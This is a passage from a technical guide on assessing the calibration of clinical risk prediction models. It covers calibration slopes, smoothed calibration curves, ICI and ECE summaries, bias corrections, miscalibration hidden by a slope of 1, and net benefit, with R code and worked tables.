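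Medical papers also differ in how they compute the slope. Two of the 33 that Stevens and Poppe reviewed computed slopes across tenths of predicted risk. Survival models have a valid counterpart to the logistic slope. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* describes fitting a Cox model to the new patients, with the old model's linear predictor as the only input, and interpreting the coefficient in the same way as the logistic slope.

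A published slope is comparable with the ones discussed here if the regression used individual outcomes instead of group averages, put the predictions on the logit scale (or the equivalent for that type of model), and estimated an intercept freely where the model has one. If the methods section doesn't give these details, the paper's calibration plot may help. A reported slope close to 1 when the plot shows predictions that are clearly too extreme suggests that the slope was calculated in a different way.

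## Draw a smoothed calibration curve and measure its distance from the diagonal

Unlike the calibration slope, a smoothed calibration curve shows where on the scale a model goes wrong. Drawing one takes four steps.

1. Choose a smoother, which is a method for fitting a curve without fixing its shape in advance.
2. Fit the outcomes (0 or 1) on the predicted probabilities or their logits.
3. Plot the fitted event rate against the predicted probability, with the diagonal, a confidence band and a histogram of the predictions.
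4. End the curve where the data run out.

The event happens more often than predicted where the curve lies above the diagonal, and less often where it lies below. An overfitted model's curve usually starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Van Calster and colleagues' curve for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, lies above the diagonal almost everywhere, as expected from a calibration-in-the-large of 0.81.

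In R, `pmcalibration(y, p, smooth = "gam", ci = "pw")` does the first three steps. The manual, Rhodes's *Calibration Curves for Clinical Prediction Models*, lists six smoothers.

### How the smoothers work

Loess fits a separate regression at every point on the curve. To estimate the event rate at a prediction of 0.20, it takes the cases with predictions nearest to 0.20, gives the closer ones more weight, and fits a line or a quadratic to their outcomes by least squares. The fitted value at 0.20 is the height of the curve there. A case at distance d from 0.20 gets the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the edge of the window. A case halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way there has a weight of 0.02.

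The span is the share of all cases in each window. With 1,000 cases and R's default span of 0.75, every window holds 750 cases. A small span lets the curve follow chance patterns, while a large one can flatten real bends. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, compared spans of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on simulated data and settled on 0.75, where the curves varied least between samples. But they compared spans only for correctly specified models, whose true calibration curve is a straight line, so the comparison could show the harm from too little smoothing but not from too much.

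Loess treats the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers, so its curve can go below 0 or above 1. R also has an older version, `lowess`, which by default gives less weight to cases far from the curve. When the event is rare, those are mostly the cases where it occurred, so analysts should turn this feature off with `iter = 0`.

A restricted cubic spline lets the straight line of the logistic recalibration model bend. The analyst chooses several points on the logit scale, called knots. Between neighbouring knots the fitted line is a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join smoothly. Beyond the outermost knots the line is straight, which avoids the erratic behaviour of polynomials near the ends of the data (*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, 2026). Three knots add one coefficient to the recalibration model, and each further knot adds another. If all the added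 coefficients are zero, the curve is the same as the one from the intercept and slope alone.

The spline uses logits because the log odds are a curved function of the predicted probability, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1, where the spline has to be straight. Rhodes's package converts predictions to logits by default.

A generalized additive model (GAM) requires fewer choices from the analyst. It fits a very flexible spline by maximizing the log-likelihood minus a penalty for bending, and the software chooses the strength of the penalty from the data. If the data contain little evidence of a bend, the fit is close to the straight line of logistic recalibration.

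Isotonic regression assumes only that the event rate never falls as the prediction rises. The software sorts the cases by prediction and treats each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower event rate than the group before it, the software merges the two. Suppose eight cases, in order of prediction, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Cases 2 to 4 merge into a group with a rate of 1/3, and cases 5 to 7 into one with a rate of 2/3, so the curve rises in steps from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

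Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, recommend isotonic regression for reliability diagrams because it has no settings to choose. One disadvantage is that it draws a staircase instead of a smooth curve. On one set of rain forecasts, the curve gave an event rate of 12.5% for all forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% for all those between 40% and 81%. Isotonic regression also needs more data. When predictions can take any value, halving the error takes eight times as many cases instead of the usual four.

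### Confidence bands and the ends of the curve

The most common confidence band extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the curve at each point. Its 95% coverage applies to each point separately, so the band of a perfectly calibrated model will miss the diagonal somewhere more than 5% of the time. Rhodes's package can also produce a band by bootstrapping the cases or by simulating new coefficients for the fitted curve.

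Dimitriadis and colleagues describe another kind of band, the consistency band, which surrounds the diagonal instead of the curve. The software simulates outcomes as if every predicted probability were correct, redraws the curve for each simulation, and marks the range containing, say, 90% of the curves at each prediction. A curve outside this range is unlikely to come from a calibrated model. Both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent.

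A calibration curve is usually least reliable at its ends. In the CalibrationCurves demonstration, the loess curve gives an event rate of 5% at the lowest prediction, 0.6%, but the band there runs from 0 to 18% and so includes the prediction. In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations of a correct model, the curves varied little over the range that contained most cases, but widely at the highest predictions.

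The histogram shows which part of the curve is based on many cases. Some authors also omit the ends of the curve. For example, in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) draw their simulated curves only from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the predictions. With 1,000 cases, this removes the parts of the curve that depend on the ten lowest and ten highest predictions.

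### Plots that group the cases

Before smoothers were common, analysts split the cases into groups, typically ten of equal size, and plotted each group's event rate against its average prediction. Many papers still do. Van Calster and colleagues object that the result depends on how the analyst forms the groups and that one group can contain cases with very different predictions.

The number of bins can strongly affect a calibration plot. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins, and the three plots look drastically different. The one with ten bins has a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, which the plots from isotonic regression don't have. Grouping also wastes information. In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations, ten groups gave the same picture as loess on average, but the event rates varied more from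 sample to sample.

### What loess curves detected in simulated models

Austin and Steyerberg tested whether a loess curve reveals that a logistic regression has the wrong form. For each wrong form, they simulated 500 data sets of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 cases, fitted the wrong model, and drew the curve from the same cases. They used the average of the 500 curves and the range that contained 95% of them to judge whether the problem was visible.

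| Fault | Evidence in the curves |
|---|---|
| Missing squared term, almost no curvature | none |
| Missing squared term, more curvature | clear, and stronger with more curvature |
| Missing interaction, weak or moderate | none |
| Missing interaction, strong | modest |
| Missing yes-or-no predictor and its interaction | none, at any strength or sample size |
| Wrong link function, similar to the logistic or with longer tails | none |
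| Wrong link function, with shorter tails | very modest |
| Wrong link function, with one long and one short tail | moderately strong |

The link function is the formula that turns the linear predictor into a probability.

The curve and the AUC were sensitive to different faults. In one of the scenarios with a squared term, omitting the term left the AUC at 0.881 but bent the curve away from the diagonal. Omitting a yes-or-no predictor and its interaction lowered the AUC from 0.802 to 0.691 in the strongest scenario, but the curve stayed on the diagonal for the same reason as in the example of age and smoking.

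They also simulated testing a model on new cases. The model predicted death within a year for heart failure patients, and they multiplied the true logits in the validation data by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. This factor is the calibration slope. The curves clearly showed the miscalibration at slopes of 0.6 and 0.7, but it was very hard to see at 0.9. At that slope, the event rate is about 12% where the model predicts 10%, and the gap is no larger at most other predictions. Estimating the slope would detect the error in the largest samples, because its standard error is about 0.03 with 10,000 of these patients.

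Austin and Steyerberg also fitted a regression with 11 predictors to between 200 and 10,000 cases. On the development data, the curves stayed close to the diagonal even with three events per predictor. On new cases, they reported strong evidence of overfitting even with 13 events per predictor (1,000 cases). This is hard to reconcile with the previous result, because the shrinkage formula gives an expected slope of about 0.92 at that size. They acknowledge that reading such curves is partly subjective.

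With an event rate of 1% and 500 or 1,000 cases (five or ten events), even a correct model's curves varied too much to be useful. They varied less when the model had a higher AUC, because its predictions covered more of the scale.

### Numbers that summarize the curve

It is hard to tell from plots which of two models is better calibrated, especially if the plots are in different papers. Several summary statistics measure the curve's distance from the diagonal. For each case, the gap is the absolute difference between the prediction and the height of the curve at that prediction.

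- The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average gap over all cases.
- E50 is the median gap, and E90 is the gap that 90% of cases don't exceed.
- Emax is the largest gap.
- The estimated calibration index (ECI) is the average squared gap.

*The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2019) introduced the ICI, E50 and E90 in this form, although the R package rms already computed the ICI under the name Eavg. In R, `mean(abs(fitted(loess(y ~ p)) - p))` computes the ICI from a loess curve.

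All of these except Emax depend on how many cases receive each prediction. In the earlier example with a calibration slope of 0.6, the gaps at predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.111, 0.076, 0, 0.076 and 0.111.

| Cases | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at each prediction | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.0072 |
| 4,800 at 0.5 and 50 at each of the others | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.0004 |

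The curve is the same in both rows, but the ICI is small in the second because the model is wrong for only 4% of the cases. If those are the patients whom doctors would treat, the small ICI is misleading, and the analyst can compute the ICI for only that range of predictions. When two studies have different mixes of patients, Austin and Steyerberg suggest using one study's distribution of predictions to weight the gaps in both.

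Papers use different scales for the ECI. Van Calster and colleagues mention a version divided by the ECI of a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone. The CalibrationCurves demonstration prints an ECI of 0.32 and an Emax of 0.083. The average squared gap can't exceed 0.083², or about 0.007, so the package has evidently multiplied it by 100. The demonstration prints the same Emax after a switch from loess to splines, so that Emax apparently doesn't come from the spline curve.

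Austin and Steyerberg compared four models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted each model to 9,298 patients admitted between 1999 and 2001 and tested it on 6,932 admitted in 2004 and 2005. Two of the models were logistic regressions. The other two were a random forest and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
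| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The random forest has the best Emax but the worst values on the other three measures. Logistic regression's largest gap probably lies at high predictions that few patients received, and its Emax is too uncertain to rely on. For plain logistic regression, the 95% interval for Emax runs from 0.083 to 0.452, and the estimate is 0.238 with loess, 0.158 with lowess and 0.193 with a spline. The model's ICI is 0.013 or 0.014 with all three. Austin and Steyerberg found no clear differences in Emax between the models, but both logistic regressions had better ICIs than both tree methods.

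The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups the cases, rejected all four models (p ≤ 0.0043), so it did not help in choosing between them. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated.

No ICI value is acceptable for every use, because the consequences of a wrong prediction depend on the decision. The summaries also don't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, so they can't replace the plot.

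### Binned calibration error in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which does the same job with groups of cases called bins. Its usual estimate is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |event rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b. For a language model answering questions, the event is a correct answer and the prediction is the model's confidence.

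Binning can make the ECE too low or too high. If half the cases in a bin have a prediction of 0.21 and an event rate of 0.26, and the other half have a prediction of 0.29 and an event rate of 0.24, the bin's averages are both 0.25 and it adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction is off by 0.05. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how opposite errors in one bin cancel like this. The ECE can be too high because chance makes each bin's event rate differ from its average prediction even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, that this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

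One remedy is to choose the number of bins based on the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

### Why the ICI is too high on average

Smoothing doesn't remove the upward bias. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its estimated curve will fall above or below the diagonal by chance, and the ICI counts every deviation as an error. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this folding. Suppose the curve is truly 0.01 above the diagonal at some prediction, and half of all samples put it 0.04 above while the other half put it 0.02 below. The estimated deviations average 0.01, the true value, but their absolute values average 0.03.

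If the estimated error at a point is normally distributed around the true error e with standard error σ, its absolute value has a folded normal distribution, with the mean

σ√(2/π) · exp(−e²/2σ²) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' main example, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average. At another point on the same curve, a true error of 0.045 appears as 0.047. A standard error of about 0.03 reproduces both figures.

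| True error (standard error 0.03) | Average estimated absolute error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 |
| 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0.090 | 0.090 |

The bias is largest when the true error is 0 and almost disappears once the error is three standard errors from 0. At a true error of 0, the formula reduces to σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the noise floor. The noise floor averaged over all cases is the expected ICI of a perfectly calibrated model, so an ICI close to that average is not evidence of miscalibration.

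The noise floor is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so raw comparisons between groups of different sizes are unfair. If a model is equally well calibrated for two ethnic groups, but one has a tenth as many patients, the smaller group's noise floor is about three times as high. An audit could wrongly report that the model is worse calibrated for that group.

### Four corrections

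Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose four corrections, which need only the curve and its standard error at each case.

The plug-in method treats the estimated error as the true error, uses the formula to calculate how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. The corrected error is negative when the estimated error is below 0.436 standard errors. The local version sets each negative value to 0 before averaging over the cases, while the global version averages first and sets the average to 0 if it is negative.

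Inversion instead estimates the true error as the one that would produce the observed gap on average. The local version does this separately for each case and sets the error to 0 wherever the gap is below the noise floor. The global version assumes that the true errors are the estimated errors multiplied by a single number k between 0 and 1, and finds the k for which the expected ICI equals the observed ICI.

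When the observed gap is 0.025 and its standard error is 0.03, the plug-in method subtracts 0.007 and leaves 0.018. Inversion gives 0.009, much closer to the true error of 0.010 in the example. The plug-in method corrects too little because it computes the correction from a gap that folding has already enlarged, and the correction shrinks as the gap grows.

Global inversion takes a few lines of R, here with a loess curve:

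```
g <- predict(loess(y ~ p), se = TRUE)
e <- abs(g$fit - p)
s <- g$se.fit
folded <- function(m, s) s*sqrt(2/pi)*exp(-m^2/(2*s^2)) + m*(2*pnorm(m/s) - 1)
k <- uniroot(function(k) mean(folded(k*e, s)) - mean(e), c(0, 1))$root
k * mean(e)
```

If `mean(e)` is at or below the noise floor, `mean(s)*sqrt(2/pi)`, the corrected ICI is 0 and the search for k should be skipped. On a data set of 248 people that comes with R, Sadatsafavi and colleagues obtained a raw ICI of 0.055, a floor of 0.043 and a k of 0.68, which gives a corrected ICI of 0.038.

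### How well the corrections work

The GUSTO-I trial of heart attack treatment is large enough to show the bias in real patients. Of its 40,830 patients, 7% died within 30 days. Sadatsafavi and colleagues set aside 32,000 for validation and fitted the same seven-predictor logistic regression twice, once to the other 8,830 patients and once to 500 of them. They computed the ICI on validation samples of different sizes and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives the averages.

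| Validation patients | Fitted to 8,830: raw | Fitted to 8,830: global inversion | Fitted to 500: raw | Fitted to 500: global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The model fitted to 8,830 patients is well calibrated, with a true ICI of probably about 0.004. On 500 validation patients, its raw ICI is three times that, barely above the noise floor of 0.0120. Global inversion removes most of the excess, lowering the estimate to 0.0067. The bias also makes well and poorly calibrated models look more alike. With 32,000 validation patients, the model fitted to 500 patients has an ICI 3.6 times that of the model fitted to 8,830, but with 500 validation patients the ratio is only 1.5. Global inversion raises this ratio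 to 2.1.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues used simulations, where the true ICI is known. They developed models on 1,000 cases, with some models missing a squared term or an interaction, and validated them on 250 to 4,000 cases, repeating each scenario 1,000 times. They also tested the true model, which has an ICI of 0. These are the results with loess.

| Estimate of the ICI | True model: average estimate | Miscalibrated models: average bias | Miscalibrated models: average distance from the truth |
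|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0245 | 0.0087 | 0.0127 |
| Local plug-in | 0.0180 | 0.0044 | 0.0112 |
| Local inversion | 0.0149 | 0.0030 | 0.0110 |
| Global plug-in | 0.0139 | 0.0026 | 0.0112 |
| Global inversion | 0.0083 | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |

Global inversion cuts the raw ICI of a perfectly calibrated model by two thirds. For miscalibrated models, it removes nearly three quarters of the bias but makes the estimates vary more between samples, so the typical estimate is hardly any closer to the truth. With a GAM, the average distance from the truth rose by 10%. The correction is therefore most useful when a model may be well calibrated or when the groups to be compared differ in size, and much less useful for a clearly miscalibrated model in a large sample.

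Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion for all the summaries. With a perfect model, it reduced the average E90 estimate from 0.046 to 0.015, while the other corrections left it above 0.040. All four corrections assume that the smoother itself is unbiased. If the smoother flattens a real bend, the raw ICI is already too low, and a correction lowers it further.

Folding also affects confidence intervals. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ICI of 0, but its bootstrap samples all have an ICI above 0, so the usual interval can never include the true value. Applying a global correction inside each bootstrap sample can reduce some of these ICIs to 0, which allows the interval to include 0, but nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

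### Estimating the error on held-out cases

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-validation to avoid folding. The method fits a recalibration function to four fifths of the cases and uses it only to judge whether each prediction in the remaining fifth is too low or too high. It then takes the average over all predictions, using Y − p for those judged too low and p − Y for those judged too high. If every judgement is right, this gives the true average gap, apart from chance. A wrong judgement subtracts a gap that should have been added, so the estimate is too low on average, rather than too high.

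To test it, they took 176 classifiers with yes-or-no outcomes and simulated new outcomes from known event rates, so they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fit the curve and measure the gaps on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated data sets. The cross-validated versions overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the default version typically recovered 84% of the true error. The default version was still only about as accurate as the ordinary ECE with 15 equally large bins. It also gives only the average gap, while global inversion can correct E50 and E90 as well.

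Methods that use the same cases twice were better than cross-validated ones at ranking the eight classifiers in each data set from best to worst calibrated. The error estimates for classifiers tested on the same cases are probably biased upward by similar amounts, which does little harm to a ranking.

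## Find miscalibration that leaves the slope at one

A model can have a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration-in-the-large of 0 and still give wrong probabilities over most of its range. Logistic recalibration fits a straight line on the logit scale, and that line can lie exactly on the diagonal even when the calibration curve bends away from it. The smoothed curve shows these errors if the sample is large enough, but it misses errors of another kind.

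### An example with five groups

Suppose a model sorts its cases into five equally large groups, with the predictions and true event rates in the table.

| Predicted probability | Logit | True event rate | Gap | Gap × logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.197 | 0.060 | −0.040 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.404 | 0.104 | −0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.596 | −0.104 | −0.088 |
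| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.940 | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 |

The score equations, which determine the recalibration intercept and slope, require the gaps to sum to zero both before and after multiplication by the logit. Both sums are zero here, so the slope is 1 and both intercepts are 0. (The rate of 0.404 is rounded from 0.4037. With the rounded figure the slope is 0.9996.)

But the predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 are each off by about 10 percentage points, and the average absolute gap is (0.040 + 0.104 + 0 + 0.104 + 0.040)/5 = 0.058. That is about three quarters of the average gap of 0.075 over the same five predictions in the earlier example, a model with a slope of 0.6 that most analysts would reject.

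This happens because the slope varies between neighbouring groups. From a predicted probability of 0.1 to 0.3, the true logit rises 1.75 times as fast as the predicted one. It rises only 0.46 times as fast from 0.3 to 0.7, then 1.75 times as fast again from 0.7 to 0.9. The predictions are too extreme in the middle of the range and not extreme enough towards the ends, and the regression averages these errors to a slope of 1.

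Collecting more data doesn't help the two-degree-of-freedom test of the intercept and slope detect this miscalibration. With 1,000 cases in each group, the test statistic averages about 1.8, against a critical value of 5.99, and a million cases in each group wouldn't change that average. With 1,000 cases in each group, a test that compares observed with expected events in the five groups would average about 143, against a critical value of 11.1.

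The score equations impose only two conditions on the five gaps, one per group, so an analyst could choose three of the gaps almost freely and solve for the other two. Here are two more sets of event rates with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

| Predicted probability | Event rate, gaps reversed | Event rate, predictions too low at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.280 |
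| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.440 |
| 0.7 | 0.804 | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.950 |

The slope of the line of best fit through a calibration curve, which some researchers report, has the same problem. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on survival models, constructs badly miscalibrated curves for which this slope is close to 1, and notes that the intercept can also be 0.

### Models that produce such curves

Van Calster and colleagues created this kind of error in two simulations with 10,000 patients each. In Example 6, the case described earlier, the model used a skewed biomarker without taking its logarithm. The true log odds rise by a fixed amount each time the biomarker doubles, but the model's log odds rise by a fixed amount per unit, so a change from 1 to 2 raises them as much as a change from 9 to 10. A straight line fitted to a curve that flattens out is too high at both ends and too low in the middle.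 In Example 7, the model left out a strong interaction between two of its four predictors.

In both examples, the curve from the intercept and slope lay exactly on the diagonal, and only the flexible curve showed a fault. Van Calster and colleagues drew these plots on the development data, where the slope of such a model is always 1. The slope would also have been close to 1 in new patients from the same population, because a model with so few weights hardly overfits 10,000 patients, but the flexible curve would still have bent away from the diagonal.

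In *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026) test separately for four faults that correspond to the four levels of calibration: a wrong average, a wrong slope, a curved relation between the predicted logit and the risk, and errors among patients who share a prediction. They applied their procedure to SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill adults in five American medical centres, 26% of whom died in hospital. They fitted a logistic regression with splines for seven physiological measurements to a random half of the patients and tested it on the other 4,437.

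The average prediction was 26.6% and the death rate was 26.0%. The procedure detected no error in the average or the slope, but it did detect a curved relation (p = 0.005). Relying on a slope close to 1 would therefore have missed this error, though the p-value doesn't measure how large the bend was. The slope may also have been slightly off, because the smallest slope error with an 80% chance of detection ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 across the SUPPORT analyses.

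### How often the simple test is good enough

If curved errors were common and large, a test of only the intercept and slope would detect miscalibration less often than a flexible test. Ebrahim checked this in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* by applying 11 tests to predictions for simulated patients, whose true risks he knew, and relating each test's rejection rate to the true ICI. The paper calls the two-degree-of-freedom test the Cox test. Two of the more flexible tests were the GiViTI calibration belt, which adds powers of the logit to the recalibration model, and EDGE, which groups the cases and looks for a few typical patterns in the gaps.

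The three tests had almost the same power. At a true ICI of 0.01, each rejected 40.0% to 41.7% of the time, and at 0.05 about 98%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten groups rejected 35% of the time at 0.01. Ebrahim developed EDGE, so he had no obvious reason to favour the Cox test.

The result probably arose because the models' main fault was overfitting, which the slope measures well. The curves and interactions missing from FLIC, the penalised logistic regression, seem to have added little to its total error. The rejection rates also combine all the models, scenarios and validation sizes, so they could hide a few scenarios in which the Cox test did badly. They are good evidence about typical regressions on small medical data sets, but much weaker evidence about models with large curved errors.

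None of these tests is sensitive to small errors, since a rejection rate of 40% means that six in ten models with an ICI of 0.01 passed. Ebrahim also applied the tests in sequence. When the Cox test rejected a model, he corrected its intercept and slope on 500 further patients and then applied EDGE. Of the models that then passed, only 47% to 52% had a true ICI within his limit of 0.015 (0.0045 at the 3% event rate). Some of the remaining error must have come from estimating the correction on only 500 patients, but a model can pass a flexible test after its slope has been corrected and still be inadequately calibrated.

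Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, built the errors in directly and got a less favourable result for the Cox test. It was the most powerful of the four tests they compared when the predicted logit was a straight-line function of the true one, as expected from theory, but it could have low power when the relation was curved. In one curved scenario, true logits of 1, 2 and 3 became predicted logits of 0.5, 2 and 4.5, so patients with true risks of 73%, 88% and 95% had predictions of 62%, 88% and 99%.

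The bridge test needs no groups and no smoothing. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction and keeps a running total of Y − p, the outcome minus the prediction. If the model is calibrated, the total wanders randomly around zero. The test divides the total by the square root of Σ p(1 − p). The end point of the resulting path tests the average prediction. The largest distance between the path and a straight line from its start to its end tests the shape of the calibration curve. A distance above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. The two p-values are independent in large samples, so the test combines them into one.

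In the five-group example with 1,000 cases per group, the running total falls to −40 after the first group, climbs to 64 after the second, stays there through the third, drops back to −40 after the fourth and ends at 0. Dividing 64 by √850 gives 2.2, which is clearly significant. With 200 cases per group the result is only 0.98, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a running total. At that size, a test on the five groups would still easily detect the miscalibration. The bridge test is better suited to errors that keep the same sign over a long stretch of predictions.

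### When the slope is enough

The intercept and slope describe the whole calibration curve when the true logits are a straight-line function of the predicted ones. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give an example that fits this form exactly: naive Bayes, which combines its inputs as if they were independent. If it receives k copies of one well-calibrated input, it raises the odds to the power k. With two copies, an 80% chance (odds of 4) becomes a prediction of 94% (odds of 16). The calibration slope is 1/k, here 0.5, and there is no other error.

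Kull and colleagues also propose a curve with separate coefficients for the two ends of the scale:

logit(event rate) = c + a·ln(p) − b·ln(1 − p).

When a and b are equal, this is logistic recalibration with a slope of a. When they differ, predictions near 0 need a different correction from predictions near 1, and a single slope can only average the two corrections.

A validation sample may also be too small to assess more than the slope. Suppose the five-group example had 200 validation cases, 100 of them with the event, the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for the slope. Each group would have 40 cases, and the standard error of the event rate at a prediction of 0.3 would be about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be 3.5 points, about a third of the gap.

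Van Calster and colleagues recommend drawing the calibration curve on development data, where the slope is uninformative, because the curve can still show that the model is missing a logarithm or squared term.

### What the smoothed curve misses

A smoothed curve groups patients only by their predictions, so it can't reveal errors that cancel among patients with the same prediction. In Example 8, Van Calster and colleagues show this with the ten million validation patients from their earlier simulation and a model in which two of the four weights were too large and two were too small. The flexible curve lay on the diagonal, but the event rates for individual combinations of predictor values were scattered around it.

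A model with the wrong weights can still have a perfect calibration curve, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a disease has two risk factors that are independent of each other, each present in half of the patients and coded as −1 when absent and 1 when present. Their true weights are 0.4 and 0.8, with a constant of 0, but the model gives both a weight of 0.6.

| Factor A | Factor B | Predicted probability | True event rate |
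|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Present | Absent | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Absent | Present | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Present | Present | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Half of the patients with a prediction of 0.50 have the event, so the curve is on the diagonal, the slope is 1 and the ICI is 0. But the prediction is off by 10 percentage points for everyone with only one risk factor. A correction that uses only the predicted probability can't fix this, because it would change both groups' predictions by the same amount.

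Detecting such errors requires the predictors themselves. In Ebrahim's simulation, the le Cessie–van Houwelingen test, which compares patients with similar predictor values, was the most sensitive to small errors. At a true ICI of 0.01, it rejected 56% of the time, compared with about 40% for the Cox test, GiViTI and EDGE. Part of this advantage probably came from errors that the ICI doesn't measure.

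Ebrahim and colleagues found a larger difference when they left a U-shaped effect, a threshold effect or an interaction out of the model. With 1,000 validation patients, their procedure detected the fault in 96% to 100% of data sets, the calibration belt in 53% to 77%, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in 46% to 58%. The last two tests are based only on predictions, and they could detect the fault only because each omission also bent the calibration curve somewhat.

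Calibration curves missed errors in real patient data from SUPPORT. Ebrahim and colleagues developed two models on patients with acute conditions such as respiratory failure and coma, and tested them on patients with chronic conditions such as heart failure and cancer. The models predicted death rates of 40.0% and 37.7%, but the actual rate was 10.4%. They corrected the predictions using a random half of the chronic patients. On the other half, the calibration curves were close to the diagonal, but the tests still found errors among patients with the same prediction (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

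### Why moderate calibration prevents harmful decisions

In their proof that a moderately calibrated model does no worse on average than treating everybody or nobody, Van Calster and colleagues score decisions by net benefit. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. The net benefit is

(true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of patients, true positives are treated patients who have the event, and false positives are treated patients who don't. The threshold t expresses how doctors weigh the two. A threshold of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so treating one patient who needs it is worth treating four who don't. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. A model is harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of treating nobody or treating everybody.

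The result follows from looking at one group of patients at a time. If a group's event rate is r, treating the group contributes, per patient,

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when r is above t and negative when r is below it. Under moderate calibration, each group's event rate equals its predicted probability, so the model treats exactly the groups whose contribution is zero or positive. Their total can't be negative, so the model is at least as good as treating nobody. Treating everybody adds only groups with negative contributions, so the model is at least as good as that too.

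A model with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 can still be harmful. Suppose doctors use the model whose predictions were too low at both ends to treat 1,000 patients, with a threshold of 12%. They leave the 200 patients with a prediction of 10% untreated, but 15% of them, or 30 patients, have the event. Treating them would add 30 − 170 × 0.12/0.88, or about 7 true positives after allowing for the unnecessary treatments, so treating everybody is better than using the model. The original five-group model isn't harmful at any threshold, but at a threshold of 35% it leaves a group with a 40% risk untreated.

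Van Calster and colleagues also calculated the net benefit of an overfitted model (their Example 9), which was harmful at some thresholds. After flexible recalibration on ten million patients, the model was no longer harmful at any threshold, but the true model still had a higher net benefit.

The guarantee is modest. A model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone is moderately calibrated, but using it amounts to treating everybody or nobody, whichever is better at that threshold, so it does no harm but doesn't improve decisions either.

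The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example with two risk factors, doctors using a 45% threshold would treat everyone with a predicted risk of 50%. These patients benefit as a group, but those with only factor A have a true risk of 40% and would be better off untreated.

No real model is exactly calibrated, and even one whose curve is close to the diagonal can do some harm. The harm is limited because a wrong prediction changes a decision only when the prediction and the true event rate are on opposite sides of the threshold t. The loss per patient is then at most the gap between them divided by 1 − t. For a gap of 2 percentage points at a threshold of 20%, the loss is at most 0.025, or 25 true positives per 1,000 patients in the affected group.

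## Check an ordinal model threshold by threshold

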